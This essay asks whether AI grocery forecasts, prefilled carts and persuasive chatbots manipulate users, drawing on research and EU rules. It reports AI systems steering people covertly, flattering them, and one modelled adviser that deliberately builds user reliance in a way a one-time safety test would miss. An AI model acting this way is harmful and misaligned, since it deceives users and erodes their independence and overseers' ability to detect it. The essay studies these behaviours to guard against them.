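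Each feature is hard to apply. Without intent, the definition would cover a system that influenced someone harmfully once, by accident, while trying random actions. Harm has to be measured against a baseline, and a household's old habits are a poor one because habits change anyway. A group of households that never saw the list would be a better baseline, but someone would still have to judge whether the difference between the groups was bad.

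Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably essential to manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree is being coerced. The claim about coercion seems too strong, because a shopper who is annoyed by a prefilled cart but can empty it in a few taps isn't being coerced.

### When the platform knows more than the user

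*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) shows how better prediction can harm users who see every offer and can decline it. In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products. Each product is good or bad, and some bad ones are "glossy", meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. The gloss could be attractive packaging or a delayed cost. The platform has data on similar customers, so it knows which products are glossy. The user learns only from experience, and their only mistake is not realising what the platform knows.

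Suppose half of all snack bars are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. Once the gloss has worn off, a regular buyer takes a month on average to notice the fault. If the gloss lasts ten months on average, someone who buys a glossy bar has an 82 percent chance of noticing nothing in the first three months. A buyer who has noticed nothing by then thinks the bar has a 70 percent chance of being good. The platform knows it is bad, because only bad products are glossy in this model. If the gloss lasted three days on average, the chance of noticing nothing for three months would be under 6 percent.

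Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's knowledge benefits users when gloss fades quickly, because the platform then mostly guides them to better products. When gloss lasts, users are worse off and the platform's profits rise. In that case, a wider range of products harms users further, since the platform has more glossy ones to choose from. The result depends on users inferring nothing from what the platform offers them. A shopper who wondered why the app kept suggesting a certain bar would be harder to exploit.

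### Accurate forecasts can still be at fault

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that typical self-fulfilling forecasts have something wrong with them even when they are accurate and nobody intends any harm. Such forecasts usually begin with what they call a process mistake, which is treating something as fixed when one's own actions affect it. Normally the forecast would turn out wrong and reveal the mistake, but a self-fulfilling forecast comes true, so nobody gets a signal that anything is wrong.

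In their example, a police force's software has a bug that makes its forecasts of crime hotspots random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. The officers record more crime there, so the forecasts look accurate. Another captain uses the forecasts only to share out the difficult patrols, without changing how many officers go where. This captain finds ordinary crime rates in the predicted hotspots and discovers the problem.

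A similar bug in a grocery app could go unnoticed for a while. If the app filled the cart with random items from the household's past orders, the household would leave some of them in, and the hit rate would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

King and Mertens also explain why it is hard to hold anyone responsible. Neither the data scientists nor the people running the app decided that the household should drink more coffee. The data scientists can say they only made a prediction, and the people running the app can say they only relied on it.

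### Five versions of the shopping list

**A plain list.** The app lists the 20 items its model rates most likely, and the model learns only from past orders. The household can see the list and knows roughly what it is for. Its members may not realise that seeing "wine" makes them more likely to buy wine, so the influence is partly hidden. But the app doesn't choose items for that effect, and none of the accounts gives much reason to call this manipulation. King and Mertens's criticism would still apply if the company presented purchases prompted by the list as proof of the model's predictive ability.

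**A prefilled cart** already holds the same 20 items when the household arrives. The household can see them, but it may not know how strongly defaults affect people. In the trial described earlier, prefilling raised the share of shoppers buying default items by nearly 48 percentage points. Like the cafeteria example, it exploits the tendency to leave things as they are. It is easier to defend if the app explains what it has done, as the researchers did with the families in the Instacart trial.

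In the padded-list case, the app replaces five likely items with high-margin products that the household rarely buys, and labels the whole list "your forecast for this week". The label is false and exploits the household's trust that the app knows its habits. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a form of manipulation, so this clearly meets their definition. The company has an incentive to mislead, intends the effect and hides it, and the household pays for things it may not want.

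Padding may also make the list less accurate. Suppose the five original items each had a 50 percent chance of being bought, and their replacements each have a 10 percent chance that rises to 30 percent when listed. The swap lowers the expected number of hits from 2.5 to 1.5. That reduces the hit rate of a 20-item list by 5 percentage points, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to do it.

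**A list tuned by live hit rate.** The company tries several models on real households and keeps the one whose listed items those households buy most often. Nobody at the company intends to influence them, but in the earlier comparison this procedure would choose the Friday app over its rival, which predicts better but has less influence.

The accounts disagree most about this case. It wouldn't be manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires intention. Carroll and colleagues would find a clear incentive in the tuning. Whether there is intent depends on what counts as the system. Neither app plans anything, but the selection process as a whole would have different results if lists stopped influencing people, so it seems to pass the test of adapting to its own effects.

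The company also becomes harder to excuse once it has measured its uplift. Carroll and colleagues mention a view, which they attribute to Baron, that human manipulation requires only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A company that has never measured its uplift may simply be careless, but one that has measured an uplift of 30 points and still advertises its 75 percent hit rate as knowledge of its customers is at least reckless.

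A household asks the app to help it eat better, and the app lists more vegetables and fewer crisps. The list is meant to influence the household and may even rely on the same inertia as the prefilled cart, but the household knows this and wants it. Carroll and colleagues give the similar example of someone asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. King and Mertens point out that when everyone treats a "prediction" as a way to bring about the outcome, it is no longer really a prediction. This list is closer to a plan, and the app should label it as one.

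However, a household that asked for more vegetables didn't consent to being sold the shop's own expensive vegetable crisps. The person who made the request may also not speak for everyone who eats the food.

| Version | Susser and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues | Acemoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | No | Little sign of it | No |
| Prefilled cart | Plausibly, if the household doesn't notice the effect | Depends on covertness and harm | Only if it favours glossy products |
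| Padded list | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the products disappoint slowly |
| Tuned by live hit rate | No, for lack of intention | Incentive present, intent arguable | Possible, if glossy products get more hits |
| Requested list | No | No, within the limits of the request | No, if it serves the household's aim |

The table applies the accounts to invented cases, and its last column takes the economic model beyond its original setting, in which the platform maximises profit rather than hits. For the app tuned by hit rate, it seems better to ask what the company knew and what it did next than to argue about whether an algorithm can intend something.

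### "It only predicted"

This defence holds for a hidden forecast. But showing the forecast has its own effects, and the company chooses whether to show it, where to put the list and whether to fill the cart.

The defence has some force for the plain list, because the company selected the items without regard to their influence. It doesn't work for the padded list, which misreports what the model predicted. For the app tuned by live hit rate, the company can test the defence by hiding some forecasts from users. If the hit rate barely falls without them, the app mostly predicted what users would have done anyway. A fall from 75 percent to 45 would mean that showing the forecasts changed what users did, so it would be wrong to say that the app only predicted.

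### "The user was free to refuse"

A household can ignore the list or delete items from the cart, so the app isn't coercing it. The app could still be manipulating it, because people who are manipulated usually could have refused. The freedom to refuse counts more against manipulation when refusing is easy and the household has a reason to consider it.

The defence also looks weaker over a year than over one shopping trip. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can act only by giving advice. A fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows the advice, and this fraction changes with use:

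ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose a household starts by following the app for 10 percent of its choices, η is 0.05 a week and δ is 0.02. After six months, it follows the app for about 62 percent of its choices, and eventually for about 71 percent. The household could have refused every week, and its tastes need not have changed, but it has got out of the habit of deciding for itself.

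Oberman then asks when an adviser rewarded for approval would deliberately build reliance. Building reliance lowers the adviser's reward at first and raises it later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A safety test that measured the adviser's influence only once, at launch, would miss this. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, and an outside cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose, but neither restores control already lost.

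This model is theoretical, and Oberman calls its equation for reliance a caricature. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a household that sees eggs on the list and decides to bake a cake. Nobody has measured η or δ for a shopping app. Still, the model shows why people who are free to refuse each suggestion may still have little independence after hundreds of them.

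### "All useful advice influences people"

Carroll and colleagues note that some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation. Their objection, which is the best one to using the word so broadly, is that almost any system in contact with people will influence them, and many are useful only because they do. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe. A graphic warning about smoking may give smokers no new information and still not be clearly manipulative.

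The objection shows that uplift alone is not a reason to condemn a list. Some of the Friday list's uplift came from reminding the household about washing powder it would otherwise have forgotten, and removing that influence would make the list worse. But the objection doesn't justify the padded list, whose influence depends on a false label.

A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the household would still want the list if it knew how the list worked. Most people would presumably keep a reminder about washing powder after learning that it was a reminder, but fewer would keep a "forecast" after learning that the shop had chosen a quarter of it for profit. This test is about whether people would approve of the influence, not whether knowing about it would stop it, on which the evidence is mixed.

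### Does knowing about the influence protect people?

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymous drug-company shares, discuss them with an AI system and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. It used the same facts about the companies with all participants, but for half of them it adapted its arguments to their values and circumstances. In that group, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the others. That group also moved further towards the AI's ranking.

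Participants who got tailored arguments noticed the tailoring, rating it at 5.57 out of 7, against 3.39 for the others, and they felt more influenced. They didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or often right. People who started furthest from the AI's ranking moved the most towards it, even though they were less convinced it was correct.

Rahman and colleagues reasonably conclude that people can recognise influence without resisting it. But the experiment can't show that awareness gives no protection, because it didn't compare people who noticed the tailoring with similar people who were kept unaware of it. Unaware participants might have moved further. The choices were also hypothetical, and all three shares were reasonable picks, so changing a ranking wasn't necessarily a mistake.

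Other experiments have varied what people are told. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among those who saw no label, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying that they were dealing with AI. It rose by only 6.3 points when the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The plain label probably failed because participants already knew they were dealing with AI. In every group, at least 98 percent knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

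Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a larger effect from warnings during the conversation. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw on-screen warnings about the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives as they talked to it. The beliefs of those who saw the warnings shifted 78 percent less towards the chatbot's aim than the beliefs of those who didn't.

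Shopping experiments are less encouraging. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. These were the shares who chose a sponsored book:

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books placed high | 22.4% |
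| Chatbot, sponsored books placed first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

The warning and labels together lowered the share by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Given the standard errors, the true reduction could also be about 12 points. Even that would be less than a third of the 38.8-point gap between the promoting chatbot and ordinary search, so the labels didn't protect most people.

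After learning which books were sponsored, participants could change their choice between keeping their book and taking a dollar. In the three groups where the chatbot promoted books, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. Most people who had kept a promoted book therefore still kept it, either because they really liked it or because they had already committed to it.

Distrust may not protect users much either. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to spend on clothing from Amazon and let them keep the change. People who used a chatbot trusted it less than others trusted ordinary search, yet they spent more. Those whose chatbot had instructions to steer them towards expensive products spent over a euro more on average than the search group. The clothes they bought had no better customer ratings, and they didn't detect the steering. *Warning labels shift perceptions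 of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which detailed warnings about an AI that flatters its users changed how people saw it but didn't make them less susceptible to its advice.

Whether a label was vague or specific doesn't fully explain whether it worked. The successful warnings explained what the system was trying to do, but the "Sponsored" labels were also specific and had little effect. Perhaps shoppers didn't mind sponsorship when any of several books would do, whereas people care more about being pushed towards a policy or a harmful decision. None of these experiments tested a shopping forecast, which influences people mostly through reminders and saved effort. Telling a household that the list makes it more likely to buy coffee would not remove that saved effort, because the coffee would be just as easy to tap.

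### What the rules cover

The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation partly through transparency. Since 2 August 2026, its Article 50 has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested that kind of label and found practically no effect on persuasion.

The Act's ban on manipulative techniques raises the same problem of intent as the list tuned by hit rate. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the law was final, discusses wording that limited the ban to techniques used "purposefully". It proposes judging this by incentives, intent and covertness, and counts a system as having intent if it shows a systematic pattern of influence aimed at an outcome. On that reading, a company couldn't escape the ban just by showing that no employee had planned the manipulation. A breach would be much easier to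 prove for a padded list than for a model chosen for its live hit rate.

A newer proposal, the draft Digital Fairness Act, applies more directly to shopping. The European Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and it would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations and says that Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. Fines could reach 6 percent of global turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

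Article 10 of the draft would ban interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers into decisions they wouldn't otherwise make, as Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains. Uplift estimates how many purchases wouldn't otherwise have happened, but it doesn't show whether the interface deceived or manipulated anyone. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes the ban as also covering designs that distort consumers' economic behaviour. If the final law covers such designs, a company might be liable for a list tuned by hit rate even if it didn't mean to manipulate anyone.

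The prefilled cart would more clearly risk breaking the proposed rules. According to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the banned practices include default options that consumers have to reject, such as extra items added automatically to the basket. The ban doesn't seem to depend on whether the items are good for the shopper, so a shop that added fruit to carts without being asked might break it too. A cart that the household had asked the app to fill should be easier to defend, since the items would have been requested.

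Under the draft, businesses using AI agents that conclude contracts would have to ask consumers, at first use, whether they want to confirm every purchase, only certain types, or none, and let them change the answer at any time. An app that ordered the items it forecast would presumably need such a setting. The draft would also restrict personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*. This restriction might cover an app that learned when a household was most tempted by crisps and suggested them then.

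In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome much of the draft but leave open whether it would protect consumers well where AI agents or personalised prices are involved.

### Displays that change the verdict

The app could ask the household what it needs before showing the forecast, then suggest only what seems to be missing. The household would start from its own plan, so both sides could see what the forecast had added. Asking first probably wouldn't remove the forecast's influence. Everyone in the study by Rahman and colleagues ranked the shares before hearing from the AI, and 47.1 percent still changed their ranking.

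A tool can also steer its user through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how a shopping assistant could favour a product by asking only about the feature on which it excels. The shopper answers truthfully but never gets to mention a feature that matters more to them. In tests without human shoppers, an explicit instruction to steer through questions had an effect, but a mild commercial instruction did not. An open question such as "What do you need this week?" therefore leaves less room for abuse than "Are you running low on coffee?"

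The tool could keep the list separate from the cart, so that the household has to tap each item to add it and no longer buys things by doing nothing. This is probably the most effective change, given how much defaults matter in the grocery trials, but it also removes some of the convenience that makes the tool useful. A compromise would be a button that fills the cart but leaves out items the household rarely buys.

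A forecasting tool should make clear what its figures mean. "Coffee, 80 percent" could mean the chance that a household buys coffee without seeing the list, the chance after seeing it, or a number chosen to sell coffee. "You bought coffee in 4 of your last 12 orders" is easier to check and doesn't predict what the household will do next. A number may still act as an anchor, as predicted star ratings did, and a list without numbers would avoid that.

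Rahman and colleagues recommend that an advisory tool show what outcome it promotes, whose goal that serves and how it used personal information. A grocery app could put a short explanation next to each item, such as "usual purchase" or "paid promotion", because the 12 people who tried an early version of Smith and colleagues' interface mostly ignored a detailed side panel but read short tags in the conversation. Since the "Sponsored" labels achieved so little, the app should also keep paid products out of the forecast.

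**People should be able to switch forecasts off.** The switch should cover the ranking of products as well as the list. The draft Digital Fairness Act would give adults a right to turn off four kinds of engagement feature, such as autoplay and notifications unrelated to their own activity, but not shopping forecasts.

A permanent switch helps only people who think to use it. The app could also offer to leave the list off one week in ten, chosen at random. The household would get some practice remembering its own shopping, and the company would learn how accurate its forecasts are when nobody sees them. Some households would forget the washing powder that week, so the app should tell them in advance that the list might be left off and let them turn it back on.
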